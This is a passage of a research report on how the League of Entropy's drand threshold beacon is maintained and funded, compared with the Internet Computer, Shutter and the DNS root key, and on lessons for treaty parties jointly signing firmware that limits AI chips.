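### What the Rust version can and cannot protect

StorSwift developed an alternative to the original Go program to reduce the risk of a single point of failure in the software, according to StorSwift's *drand-rs*, which still described the new program as a prototype in August 2025. It had reached beta by January 2026. A node running it can take part in key generation and resharing, and can sign alongside nodes running the Go version. In StorSwift's own measurements, reported in its *Drand-rs*, the new program downloaded 100,000 past rounds about three times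 as fast as the Go version.

StorSwift seems to have tried the program on its own mainnet node, but it discourages others from doing so until someone has audited the code. It had not published an official release by January. It also doesn't plan to let a Rust node act as coordinator, so every resharing will still need at least one node running the Go program.

The two programs are not fully independent either, because StorSwift based the details of the protocol on the Go code. If the Go code implements a standard incorrectly, both programs could have the same mistake, much as fastnet's wrong tag probably spread to outside programs.

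Even with a second, fully independent program, a bug in one program could still stop a drand network. Suppose 22 nodes with a threshold of 12 are divided between two programs, and a bug crashes every node that runs one of them. The remaining nodes can carry on only if there are at least 12 of them. The two programs can't both have 12 nodes, so the network would survive a crash of the less common program at most. This holds for any drand network, because the threshold is always more than half the nodes. Surviving the loss of any one program requires at least three programs. If they ran on 8, 7 and 7 nodes, at least 14 nodes would be left after any one program crashed.

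Two programs are enough to protect the key from theft if each runs on eleven nodes. A flaw that exposed the share of every node running one program would then leave a thief one share short. If only one node ran the Rust program, a flaw in the other program could still expose 21 shares, nearly twice as many as a thief needs.

The maintainers are a similar risk, because operators install what they publish. A release that secretly copied each node's share to an outsider would expose the key once twelve operators had installed it. Nothing suggests that anyone has tried this. Operators can read the code and compile it themselves, but the February 2025 flaw went unreported for eight months even though the code was public. Operators have even less time to read the code when a security patch is urgent. The key's security therefore depends partly on who publishes drand and on their finances, even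 though publishing the software doesn't give them any shares.

### From Protocol Labs to Randamu

The drand code began in a research group at EPFL and moved to a separate project in December 2019. Protocol Labs took on most of its upkeep, and drand published the company's job advertisements for a project operator and an infrastructure engineer on the drand team. Other companies also contributed. Zondax, a software firm, added unchained randomness and the ability to run several beacons from one installation, both of which the League relies on today.

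After four years, Protocol Labs made the team a separate company, Randamu, as part of a plan to turn itself into a network of independent firms. In the announcement, Yolan Romailler, Patrick McClurg, Laith Alissa and the chief executive, Erick Watson, told League members to expect little change in the near term. The announcement is undated, but Randamu existed by September 2023, when it joined a programme for start-ups.

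The beacon was free, so Randamu planned to earn money mainly from dcipher, a network that would use threshold cryptography for other tasks, such as moving assets between blockchains. On his own website, Watson mentions an early investment round of $3.3 million. In May 2025 Randamu was trying to raise its next round, and nine months later the company shut down for lack of funds.

On 20 July 2026 an administrator archived Randamu's collection of 34 code repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Most of the best-known ones belong to the company's other products. drand's own program is in a separate collection, which was not archived. Its list showed updates to six repositories in March and April 2026, after the company had closed, though some of these could have been automatic. The archive contains tools that users of the beacon may depend on, including a Rust program for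 fetching random values and code for checking BLS signatures on Ethereum-type blockchains. Anyone can still copy these tools, but Randamu will not fix new faults in them.

The project did little to announce the change. In June 2026 the latest item on its news page was McClurg's March 2025 account of the version 2 flaw. In August its website still linked to "Other Randamu Creations".

### The association's plans and its present role

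Randamu planned for the Threshold Association, founded in May 2025, to do much more than look after a beacon. It would oversee a new cryptocurrency token, $DCIPHER, which would reward operators for running nodes securely and honestly. Working groups would write standards, committees would hand out grants, and "operator councils" would certify the reliability and security of nodes. The League's published membership rules include no inspections, a gap that such a council could have filled.

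By August 2026 the Threshold Association described a narrower role for itself. Its page *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* says the association operates and maintains the League, develops the drand software and supports research. The page doesn't mention the token or any of the planned councils, and it doesn't list a board, staff or budget.

The association claims to operate the League, but it can't be running all the nodes, because the members run their own. It may coordinate ceremonies and run relays, or it may do little more than provide a legal entity for work that former Randamu employees do. Either way, the members benefit from a separate legal body that can sign contracts and hold funds whatever happens to a start-up.

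### Who pays for the upkeep

Members pay for their own nodes and staff time. The known outside funding for the shared work in 2026 comes from Filecoin's public goods programme, run by the Protocol Labs Filecoin Impact Fund.

| Announced | Recipient as listed | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | Drand Team | $120,000 | Operation and maintenance |
| 19 August 2026 | Randamu | $31,000 | Relays and quarterly resharing, through December 2026 |

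Applications for the first grant closed on 23 December 2025 (Rekhan and Daniels, 2025, *Announcing Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2*), about two months before Randamu shut down. The fund announced the award shortly after the shutdown.

The second grant is harder to explain. Filecoin lists the project as "Drand by Randamu", but it accepted applications from 26 May to 16 June 2026, when Randamu had been closed for at least three months. The name may come from an older application, or the legal entity may still exist while it is being wound up. The fund planned to complete contracts and checks of recipients' business identity after the announcement, so it should know which entity receives the money.

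It is also unclear whether the second grant adds to the first or replaces it. Karma, the platform that tracks the grants, lists milestones for the first grant, of $120,000, in all four quarters of 2026. Each covers a resharing, relays, software maintenance and an on-call rotation. If the first grant does cover the whole year, the project has $151,000 for 2026, or about $12,600 a month. But most grants in the March round ran for six months (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026, *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)*). If the first grant covered only January to June, funding fell from $20,000 a month to about $5,200.

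Even the larger total would pay for roughly one experienced engineer, while an on-call rotation needs at least two people. Cloudflare's *Future of drand* compares the beacon to DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and calls it "foundational Internet infrastructure". In the August round, Filecoin put randomness in its "Essential" category, for functions that must always have at least one healthy implementation, but gave nearly five times as much to its own documentation as to drand. Filecoin pays for more than one version of its node software so that the network doesn't depend on a single program, but it has only drand for random numbers.

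### Who does the work now

None of these documents names the people who coordinate resharings or keep the relays running, or their employers. The association says it is responsible for the League, but the grants went to the "Drand Team" and "Randamu".

Of the four founders, only Watson's current position is reasonably clear. Watson (2026) lists his own investment and advisory firm and a role as entrepreneur in residence at Protocol Labs, which includes "stewardship" of the League and drand. He doesn't say whether this involves technical work. As for the relays, the status page was still tracking Protocol Labs' nodes at the end of February 2026, so somebody, possibly Protocol Labs itself, was paying for those servers in the month Randamu closed.

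Most likely, some of the former team still maintain drand part-time, with the association as their formal home and Filecoin's money paying for the work. This would fit the grants, the code updates and Watson's description of his role. It would also mean that the work has stayed close to Protocol Labs through two changes of organization. A fund with the company's name now pays for the upkeep. According to the League of Entropy, Protocol Labs had also recruited several of Randamu's advisers, including Nicolas Gailly.

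### Signing without a maintainer

Randamu's closure did not stop the beacon. TrueNorth's *Draw Details* (2026), a record from an online raffle, shows a draw on 23 June 2026 that used a quicknet signature. The signature is 48 bytes long, the correct length for quicknet, but the date comes from the raffle's own system. Filecoin is stronger evidence, because it can't produce blocks without the beacon and was still funding it in August as a working part of its network.

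The threshold design is much of the reason the network kept running. Neither Protocol Labs nor Randamu held the network's full signing key, so no one had to hand it over when the team left Protocol Labs or when Randamu closed. If the three nodes that Randamu maintained had gone offline when it closed, a 12-of-22 network would still have had 19 nodes, more than the 12 it needs. A beacon run by Randamu alone would have needed a buyer or a successor immediately.

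However, signing needs less attention than the rest of the work. Without a maintainer, the beacon would keep producing values, but nobody would have the job of organizing the next resharing, fixing a security flaw or replacing a failed relay. The test network lost four of its twelve nodes in about nine months up to February 2024. If the mainnet lost nodes at the same rate and nobody replaced them, 22 nodes would fall below a threshold of 12 in a little over a year. This estimate could be too pessimistic, since those four losses came from a resharing and an upgrade, and an abandoned network would have neither. But operators might also switch off their nodes once they saw that nobody was in charge, which the estimate leaves out.

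Checking whether the 2026 resharings have taken place is therefore more informative than checking whether the beacon is running. Karma's milestones are only a plan. The August grant is weak evidence that the team was doing the work, because the programme pays by milestone and would have had little reason to fund the same task again if the team had neglected it.

Filecoin has a strong interest in continuing to fund drand, which makes the support more dependable than its size suggests. But the same fund also pays some of the organizations that hold key shares. In the March round, ChainSafe and StorSwift, both League members, received a total of $720,000 for other work, six times as much as drand received. If Filecoin ran short of money, the League could lose the people who coordinate its resharings while some of its operators were cutting their own costs. It would then have nobody to organize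 the replacement of the nodes it was losing.

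## How other groups run a jointly held key

The League needs people to organize each resharing, but other groups have handled this differently. The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, leaves resharing to its software. Shutter, which hides transactions on a blockchain called Gnosis Chain, creates a new key when its committee changes. The root key of the internet's domain name system (DNS) sits in hardware that a few people unlock in person, normally four times a year.

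### Resharing without a ceremony

The Internet Computer divides its nodes, which run in data centres in many countries, into groups called subnets. Each subnet runs its own blockchain and has its own threshold BLS keys. According to the Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, a subnet uses its signatures to choose which node makes the next block, to sign messages to other subnets and to give programs random numbers. The nodes therefore use their key shares in every round of block-making.

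When a subnet's membership changes, the software reshares the key without any operator having to enter a command or be at a machine at a set hour. Holders of the platform's token, not the operators, decide who belongs to the subnet. They vote on proposals to add or remove nodes through a governance system called the Network Nervous System, and the software carries out whatever passes. Excluding a member from the League takes the cooperation of at least t nodes, whereas anyone who controls enough votes on the Internet Computer can choose the share holders. The number of nodes and countries is therefore weak evidence of who ultimately controls a key there.

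The Internet Computer's *Chain-key cryptography* states that resharing makes the shares of removed nodes useless. As with drand, that is true for a single removed node, but a group of former holders large enough to meet the old threshold could still use their shares together. Nodes also keep replacing the keys they use to decrypt their shares, so an intruder who breaks in today can't decrypt shares that the node received long ago. This doesn't help if an operator copied a share at the time.

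### Proofs instead of deadlines

drand's key generation relies on complaints and answers that must arrive by a deadline, so a slow connection can cost a working node its share. An attacker who can delay messages can choose which nodes this happens to.

Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) designed the protocol in *Chainlink DKG* for Chainlink, whose networks supply outside data to blockchains. They rule out any protocol that is secure only when messages arrive on time, because assuming timely delivery "doesn't capture the reality of a wide-area distributed system". The Internet Computer's developers had similar objections to most published protocols, because some fail or become insecure when messages arrive late and others can no longer sign if a single node crashes.

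Both projects replaced the exchange of complaints and answers with proofs that anyone can check:

1. Each dealer encrypts one value for every recipient and publishes all of them together, with its commitments and a proof that the encrypted values are correct.
2. The nodes agree on the order of these packages, so that everyone uses the same ones.
3. Everyone checks the proofs without decrypting anything and ignores any package that fails.
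4. Each recipient decrypts its own values and combines them into its share.

In Chainlink's proof, the dealer hides its polynomial behind random masks. Suppose it is sharing 5 + 3x modulo 17, as in the earlier example, and one of its masks is 2 + 4x. It encrypts the mask's value at x = 2, which is 10, for node 2, and does the same for many other masks. A hash of all this material then selects some of the masks. The dealer reveals how it made the unselected ones, so everyone can check that it encrypted them honestly. For each selected mask, it publishes only the sum of the mask and its polynomial. If 2 + 4x is selected, that sum is 7 + 7x, which at x = 2 is 21, or 4 modulo 17. Node 2 decrypts its 10 and subtracts it from 4 to get its share, −6, or 11 modulo 17.

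A dishonest dealer escapes detection only if it has spoiled exactly the masks that the hash selects. If the hash selects three of ten masks, there are 120 possible selections. A real system needs far more possible selections, because a dealer can keep trying in private until the hash selects the masks it spoiled.

The Chainlink design also prevents attackers from influencing the new key, whereas drand tolerates such influence. Each dealer publishes its package locked, and the dealers jointly unlock the packages only after fixing the list of those that count, so nobody can see the others' contributions before deciding whether to take part. According to Breidenbach and colleagues, the influence that Pedersen's protocol allows attackers is harmless for some threshold signatures but makes threshold ECDSA insecure. If chips check updates with ECDSA, the parties therefore can't use drand's key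 generation unchanged.

Without deadlines, the nodes need a consensus protocol to agree on the order of the packages. If they run it themselves, fewer than a third of them may be faulty. Twenty-two nodes could therefore tolerate seven failures during a ceremony, whereas a 12-of-22 drand group can tolerate ten when it reshares. The group could use an outside blockchain instead, but it would depend on that blockchain's operators. Like any protocol, this one cannot finish if the messages never arrive, but it can wait for them safely.

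Such a design probably would not have spared the League much trouble. The League's best-documented failures came from bugs, missed upgrades and operators who ran out of time, which proofs don't fix. The clearer benefit is that recipients don't have to send any messages during Chainlink's protocol. A recipient can be offline when the others create the key, or be a backup device that never connects to a network, and still get its share later. In several League ceremonies, members who had trouble on the day ended up without a share. A government might also prefer to receive its share on an isolated machine, although it would have to use that share in the next resharing, when it becomes a dealer.

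### When an automated network stalls

On 13 November 2023, a vote added a node to a 33-node Internet Computer subnet. According to DFINITY, the Swiss foundation that develops the software, this raised a threshold from 11 to 12 and triggered a bug that was almost a year old. At the next checkpoint, the nodes could no longer validate enough partial signatures for the subnet's random values, so the subnet stalled.

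The 11 and 12 are probably the numbers of partial signatures needed, although DFINITY calls them a fault tolerance threshold. By DFINITY's own rule, a subnet needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f faulty ones, so 33 nodes tolerate ten and 34 tolerate eleven. Signing takes one more partial signature than the number of tolerated faults, which would give 11 and 12. If 12 is the number needed, twelve of the 34 nodes, about a third, could have computed the subnet's random values early, whereas drand would have required at least 18.

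Another subnet went down for 2 hours and 36 minutes on 13 May 2024. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* explains that nodes had failed to delete some very old data connected with threshold ECDSA. After an upgrade, the software required a field that this data lacked, so the nodes could not start. A missing field had also stopped a node on the League's testnet that February, but only IPFSForce's. On the Internet Computer, the whole subnet went down because all its nodes had the same leftover data.

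The subnet lhg73 stalled three times that year. (One of the reports spells its name lgh73.)

- On 24 June its nodes began crashing and restarting at 9:05 UTC. DFINITY's *Post-mortem* gives 10:06 as the time when anyone noticed.
- On 15 September it stopped for almost eight hours because of a check for a condition that no longer applied. DFINITY fixed this by deleting the check.
- On 26 December it stopped for six hours. According to DFINITY's *Postmortem*, engineers decided after about three hours to restore the subnet with the same software and look for the cause later.

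These three stalls are weak evidence against automatic resharing, because the faults were elsewhere in the shared software, but they are better evidence about recovery. In June, DFINITY started the repair on a node it controlled, and a governance proposal halted the subnet four minutes later. In December, a voter on DFINITY's forum supported the three recovery proposals after the network had already carried them out, so enough others must have voted within hours on the night after Christmas.

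The League has no comparable way to restart its members' machines. The Internet Computer's speed depends on an outside vote that can halt the nodes or change which nodes hold the key. States might want that speed, but they would be less likely to accept such a vote.

### A new key for each committee

Shutter uses a threshold key to stop traders from profiting by reading other people's transactions before they take effect. Users encrypt their transactions before submitting them. Once a transaction's place in the next block is fixed, a small committee of "keypers" releases the key that decrypts it. Each keyper computes part of this key from its own share, much as League nodes make a signature that opens a timelocked file. The keypers do this repeatedly because a new block is due on Gnosis Chain every five seconds.

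Enough colluding keypers could read transactions early and trade on them. If too many keypers are absent, encrypted transactions have to wait, though users can still submit ordinary ones.

When Shutter's committee changes, the new keypers generate a fresh key instead of resharing the old one. Former keypers may keep their shares, but they can't use them to open transactions that users encrypt to the new key. This works for Shutter because a transaction has to stay secret only briefly and users' software can look up the current key. Changing keys was far more disruptive for the League when it retired fastnet.

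### A key behind two locked doors

Since 2010, digital signatures have protected the addresses that DNS gives out from tampering. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes the root key as the system's single trust anchor. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, have a copy of the public key. Anyone who could use the private key could take the first step toward forging answers that those resolvers would accept.

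ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and numbers, manages the root key through its IANA department. ICANN rarely needs to use this key because Verisign, an American company, signs the root's data day to day with a separate one. ICANN uses the root key to sign the keys Verisign will use over the coming months.

Complete copies of the root key, rather than shares of it, are stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing the key, at El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) describes who can unlock them. At each site, seven trusted members of the internet community hold credentials, and three must take part. Another seven hold credentials for recovering the key from backups, which requires five of them. ICANN recruits these 21 representatives from around the world,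 and they also watch the ceremony.

| Task | Credential holders | Needed | Absences that prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key at one site | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Recover it from backups | 7 | 5 | 3 |

These thresholds depend on locks and on the hardware's design. A thief who extracted the key from one module would have the whole key, whereas breaking into one League node would yield only one share. The new modules ICANN chose in 2024 have identical credentials at both sites, so only the keys to the safe deposit boxes tie a representative to one building. ICANN considers its physical controls sufficient.

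It does have outsiders check them. In June 2026 IANA (2026) announced the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. The League publishes nothing similar about its operators.

### The safe that would not open

ICANN had scheduled its fortieth root KSK ceremony for 21:00 UTC on 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, during routine maintenance, staff found they couldn't open one of the safes. Kim Davies announced the postponement that night in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) and said the ceremony might move to Virginia.

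Davies, who heads IANA, then briefed the community representatives and scheduled repairs for 14 February (Davies, *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The repairs took longer than planned, and a locksmith had to drill out the lock (The Register, 2020). Workers opened the safe the next day, and Davies set the ceremony for midnight UTC, three days and three hours late (Davies, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020).

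The public probably didn't notice the delay, because ICANN signs well in advance. The February ceremony covered the period up to the end of June, so a few days' delay in the middle of the previous quarter did no harm. If the League's quicknet network fell below its threshold for three days, it would miss 86,400 rounds. The root key's operators can have weeks to fix a fault before anything breaks, provided that someone finds it early enough.

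They needed the same slack two months later, when the pandemic prevented most of the representatives from travelling to Virginia for the next ceremony, due on 23 April. InfoQ (2020) predicted that the ceremony would almost certainly not take place and described the likely fallback, in which staff in California would force open the safe deposit boxes, perhaps with a locksmith.

IANA had also suggested that representatives could send in their keys. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN went ahead. It moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near its staff, and four representatives sent their safe deposit keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Staff stood in for them. Davies's *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK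 Ceremony* (2020) provided the public with links to the script and a live video stream.

Myasoedov had a point, because three sets of credentials are enough to use the key and ICANN's staff now had access to four. The stream would have made it hard to misuse the key during the ceremony, but the outside holders could only watch that day, not block the key's use by refusing to take part.

ICANN seems to have spaced out later ceremonies too. Ceremony 41 took place in April 2020. At four a year, the April 2023 ceremony would have been number 53, but it was number 49. Signing further ahead reduces travel, but someone then has to guard the signatures until they become valid.

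### Replacing the root key

Resolvers all over the world must accept a new root key before the old one stops signing. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that signals from resolvers suggested some didn't have the new key, though the data was unreliable. ICANN postponed the change until October 2018, and it caused few disruptions.

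ICANN meant to replace the key every three years after that, but the pandemic delayed the next replacement. In April 2023 ICANN was about to create the new key when the maker of its hardware modules left the business. The modules can't export a private key to another vendor's device, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains, so ICANN couldn't move its keys to new equipment. It created the key anyway and kept it in reserve, but IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* soon warned that ICANN would probably have to abandon it. ICANN never used the key, and instead bought modules from another maker, Thales, and generated a replacement in 2024.

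Most resolvers pick up a new root key automatically after seeing it validly signed by the old one for 30 days. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the next root key's publication to 11 January 2025, 21 months before the planned switch. By July 2026, over 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had it, but these are only a sample of all resolvers. A resolver without the key would stop resolving names after the switch.

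The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. It intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

ICANN plans to destroy the old key at each site later in 2027, together with the modules there. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the first root key in 2026, seven years after its revocation, so an old key can be worth stealing long after it stops signing. The hardware's main drawback is that a key cannot leave its module, except to a backup that ICANN also controls. That restriction helps here, because witnesses can count the modules, which makes the key easier to account for than League shares, which operators can copy as ordinary files.

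ICANN is already considering another change, which would move the root key to a different signature algorithm. It asked for comments on the proposal between February and April 2026 and received 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical objections, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

### What each arrangement gains and costs

A group that signs often learns within seconds when it can no longer sign, but it has no time to make repairs before users notice. The root key's operators sign rarely, so they have time for repairs but must check for faults deliberately, as they did the day before the February 2020 ceremony. Any group that signs rarely could make the same check, whatever kind of key it has. Automation solves a different problem, the League's ceremony fatigue, by moving decisions from operators to software and to whoever governs it.

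| Arrangement | Use of the key | How holders change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Entropy | Every 3 or 30 seconds | Operators approve and run a resharing | No outside body can replace the holders | Depends on volunteers' time and a small team |
| Internet Computer | Every round of block-making | Token holders vote; software reshares | No ceremonies; recovery within hours | Voters can override operators; software faults stop whole subnets |
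| Shutter | As often as every 5 seconds | New committee generates a new key | Old shares can't open new transactions | Users must always find the current key |
| DNS root key | About four times a year | ICANN appoints representatives and issues credentials | Public witnesses; weeks to repair a fault | Whole key in each module; travel; dependence on the hardware's maker |

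## How signing chip updates differs from running a beacon

The holders of the DNS root key sign only a few times a year, and treaty parties that signed firmware for AI chips might do the same. But the treaty parties would be setting rules for machines that belong to other governments and companies.

### What the parties would sign

Many chips check a signature on their firmware whenever they start, a feature known as Secure Boot. The chip hashes the firmware, checks the signature against a public key stored in its hardware, and runs the firmware only if the check passes. Rollback protection also prevents a return to an older version. The manufacturer normally holds the private key. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused in at manufacture and verifies signed firmware when it boots, as Ansari describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

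Whoever controls the signing key can change what a chip will do long after its owner has bought it. Under a treaty, the firmware could stop the chip from training a model with more than a set amount of computation unless the model had passed certain safety checks. The signers could later raise, lower or remove that limit.

Joint signing protects the key, but an attacker with physical access to the chip may not need it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, making it accept unsigned firmware.

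### Proposals, but no working scheme

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the most detailed proposal, a three-part report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. This small extra processor would monitor the chip's work and apply the rules.

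*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states would control the rules. A small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, would each have a public key. The factory would put these keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. In the basic version, the processor accepts new firmware only if every approver has signed it. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months. The chip locks if, by then, the owner has not installed a newer update and the approvers have not extended the old one.

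Other proposals are less specific about signing:

- Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could require multiparty control features on advanced chips.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have a national regulator or treaty body issue licences that let a chip do a limited amount of computation.
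- Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list firmware updates that would restrict chips already in use to running finished models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements. Three include licences enforced by firmware, but the comparison has no category for joint signing of updates. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and put multiparty control of training runs and operating licences in the lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype existed. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Neither survey reports a treaty of this kind in force or a jointly signed update on any chip.

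### Separate keys or one group key

In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for the flexHEG design, the chip has a list of authorized signers, each with its own public key. The chip hashes the firmware, checks the signatures one by one, ignores a second signature from the same signer, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. Unlike drand's operators, the signers never create a shared key, so they have nothing to reshare.

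| | Separate keys, as in the flexHEG pseudocode | One group key, as in drand |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | A public key for each party | A single public key |
| Replacing a party | An update changes the list on every chip | The parties reshare, and the chips stay as they are |
| What enough former parties could do together | Sign for chips that still have the old list | Sign for every chip, using matching old shares |
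| Who signed an update | Anyone can see | The finished signature does not show it |
| Equipment | Ordinary signing devices | Devices that can compute partial signatures |

Separate keys appeal to states because each party can be held to what it signed and can keep its key in an ordinary hardware security module. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that the firmware of common modules does not compute partial signatures, which threshold signing requires. The weakness of separate keys is that each chip has to store a list of authorized signers, which can go out of date. A chip that spent two years in a warehouse would have only the list from two years ago, and would have to install the intermediate updates in order before it could accept one from the current signers.

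A group key makes more sense when the chip's public key cannot change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes such a chip, with keys hardwired into its circuits. The chips must support whichever type of signature the parties choose. BLS signatures would not be secure against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Petrie and Aarne prefer signatures that resist quantum attack, which are easier to arrange with separate keys because each party only makes ordinary signatures.

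*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* also describes a compromise, in which a security module checks the parties' own signatures and signs once with a master key. The chip needs only one public key, and the parties can use whatever signature type the module supports. But the master key is stored whole in one device, as the DNS root key is, so the parties would have to trust whoever guarded it.

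If treaty parties chose separate keys, most of what the League has learned about key generation and resharing would not apply to them. They could still learn from its missed upgrades, lost staff and unanswered messages, because any group of organizations that guards keys for years can expect the same problems.

### A message that someone has to judge

The drand *Specification* fixes the message for every round, so a League node doesn't decide what to sign, and two honest members cannot disagree about the message.

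A party to a firmware treaty would have to find out what an update does before signing it. The update might contain a hidden way for one state to disable other states' chips, or a loophole that only its author knows about. Aarne and Petrie mention past speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the parties justify every design choice to one another.

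The League's signing record is no evidence that a group can find hidden flaws in chip updates. Its experience with its own software is more relevant, and discouraging. The flaw in version 2 went unnoticed for eight months, though nobody had tried to hide it. A state that wanted to conceal a flaw would make it harder to find than an honest mistake.

Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Each party could then review the source code, compile it on its own machines, hash the result and sign only that hash. This would stop the author from showing the reviewers one program and shipping another. It would not help if the reviewers all missed a flaw in the source code itself.

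The parties could also reduce how much they have to review. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and simple, with an open design that anyone can audit, and separate from the manufacturer's secret chip design. They also suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. Replacing all the firmware might take a supermajority, while fewer signatures might be enough to change a number within a range agreed in advance, such as a computation limit, which a reviewer can check in minutes.

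Urgent security patches would be the hardest case. The parties must see a patch to review it, and the patch shows where the flaw is. Any party could then exploit the flaw in chips that had not yet been patched, or leave its own chips unpatched to escape the rules. Signing quickly shortens this period of danger but gives reviewers less time to check that the patch is not malicious.

The parties must also agree on what their signatures certify. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes this point about signed records of what AI systems do, which can be verified across borders only once the participating governments recognize the signer, the key infrastructure and the verification policy. For firmware, that policy would have to specify which tests an update must pass and who may see the results.

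Signers who choose the message can also sign two that conflict. In a scenario from Aarne and Petrie, all the approvers agree on a stricter update, and then one or a few of them secretly extend the old version and keep using it in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists. This works only if a few parties can sign an extension on their own. If every approval takes more than half the parties, as drand's rule requires, at least one party would have to sign both versions.

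When a few signatures are enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not approve conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. The League has never needed such a device, because its nodes have only one valid message to sign in each round.

### Months between signatures

At each new round, a drand node compares the round of its latest value with the current round according to its clock, so the nodes detect a halt within 3 or 30 seconds. Members who monitor the partial signatures can also tell almost immediately when a single node has dropped out. The League's default network makes about 263,000 signatures in three months, while a flexHEG group whose updates last three months might make one in that time.

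If a party lost its key the day after signing an update, through a broken disk or a forgotten password, nobody would know until the next update had to be signed. The League's best-documented failure was of this kind, even though its nodes signed constantly. Its test network lost a third of its nodes before anyone had a pressing reason to act. The League's record is weak evidence about undetected losses of an update key, because constant signing exposed most faults that a rarely used key would hide.

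The obvious remedy is to make regular test signatures. If the parties signed a dated test message every day, they would discover a lost share within a day, instead of about six weeks later on average with one signature a quarter. Such a test needs some care:

- No chip may accept a test message as firmware. A separate domain separation tag, the kind of text that drand got wrong on fastnet, would keep the two apart.
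- The group should record each party's contribution, not just whether the test succeeded.
- Some tests should end with a real chip in a laboratory installing a harmless update, since a valid signature is useless if the chip's own checking code is faulty.

Daily tests would also require the parties to keep their keys within easy reach, which would make it easier for attackers to get them. A state that preferred to lock its share in a vault could test it once a month. With three-month updates, the parties would still have about two months to repair a fault found at the first test after signing. But the tests would have to be frequent enough to reveal a problem before a blocking group formed.

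A test cannot show whether a party still employs anyone who can review firmware. Expiring updates make the parties repeat the whole process every few months, even when they have nothing to change, so they are less likely to forget how to do it. Aarne and Petrie suggest even shorter lifetimes at first, such as one month, so that early bugs can be fixed quickly. But the chips would lock if the parties did not renew the firmware in time.

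Chip updates would be signed rarely, which in one respect makes the League's record more encouraging. The League's nodes have to produce each value within seconds, while treaty parties could take days or weeks to sign an update. A 45-minute outage like the one on the League's test network would make no difference to them. If volunteers can keep a threshold network producing values every few seconds, states with paid staff should be able to gather enough signatures four times a year, provided they agree on what to sign.

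A network that signed licences would have to sign far more often than the League does. In Petrie's off-switch design, each chip has thousands of small security blocks that stop working unless they keep receiving signed licences. Each block generates a random number, and the licence it receives is valid only for that number. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences a day for every block, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The League's default and quicknet networks together make about 32,000 signatures a day.

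A group that issued licences would notice a halt as quickly as the League does, so the League's continuous operation would be more relevant to it than to a group that only signs updates. But nothing the League has done shows that a threshold network could handle the volume of licences. Petrie suggests making each licence valid for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection before the chips stopped.

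### What a state could gain

A League member who gathered enough shares could learn random numbers early, which might be worth money in a lottery or on a blockchain. States that gathered enough keys could free their own chips from limits that their rivals still obeyed, or disable their rivals' chips. No one is known to have tried to steal the League's key, so its record is little evidence of how well the members would resist an intelligence service.

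Aarne and Petrie estimate when a state would gain by breaking an AI agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and treat losing an AI race as being as bad as a catastrophe, with a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, c the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is better if

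W · (1 − c) · p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. These inputs are guesses. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting than the formula implies.

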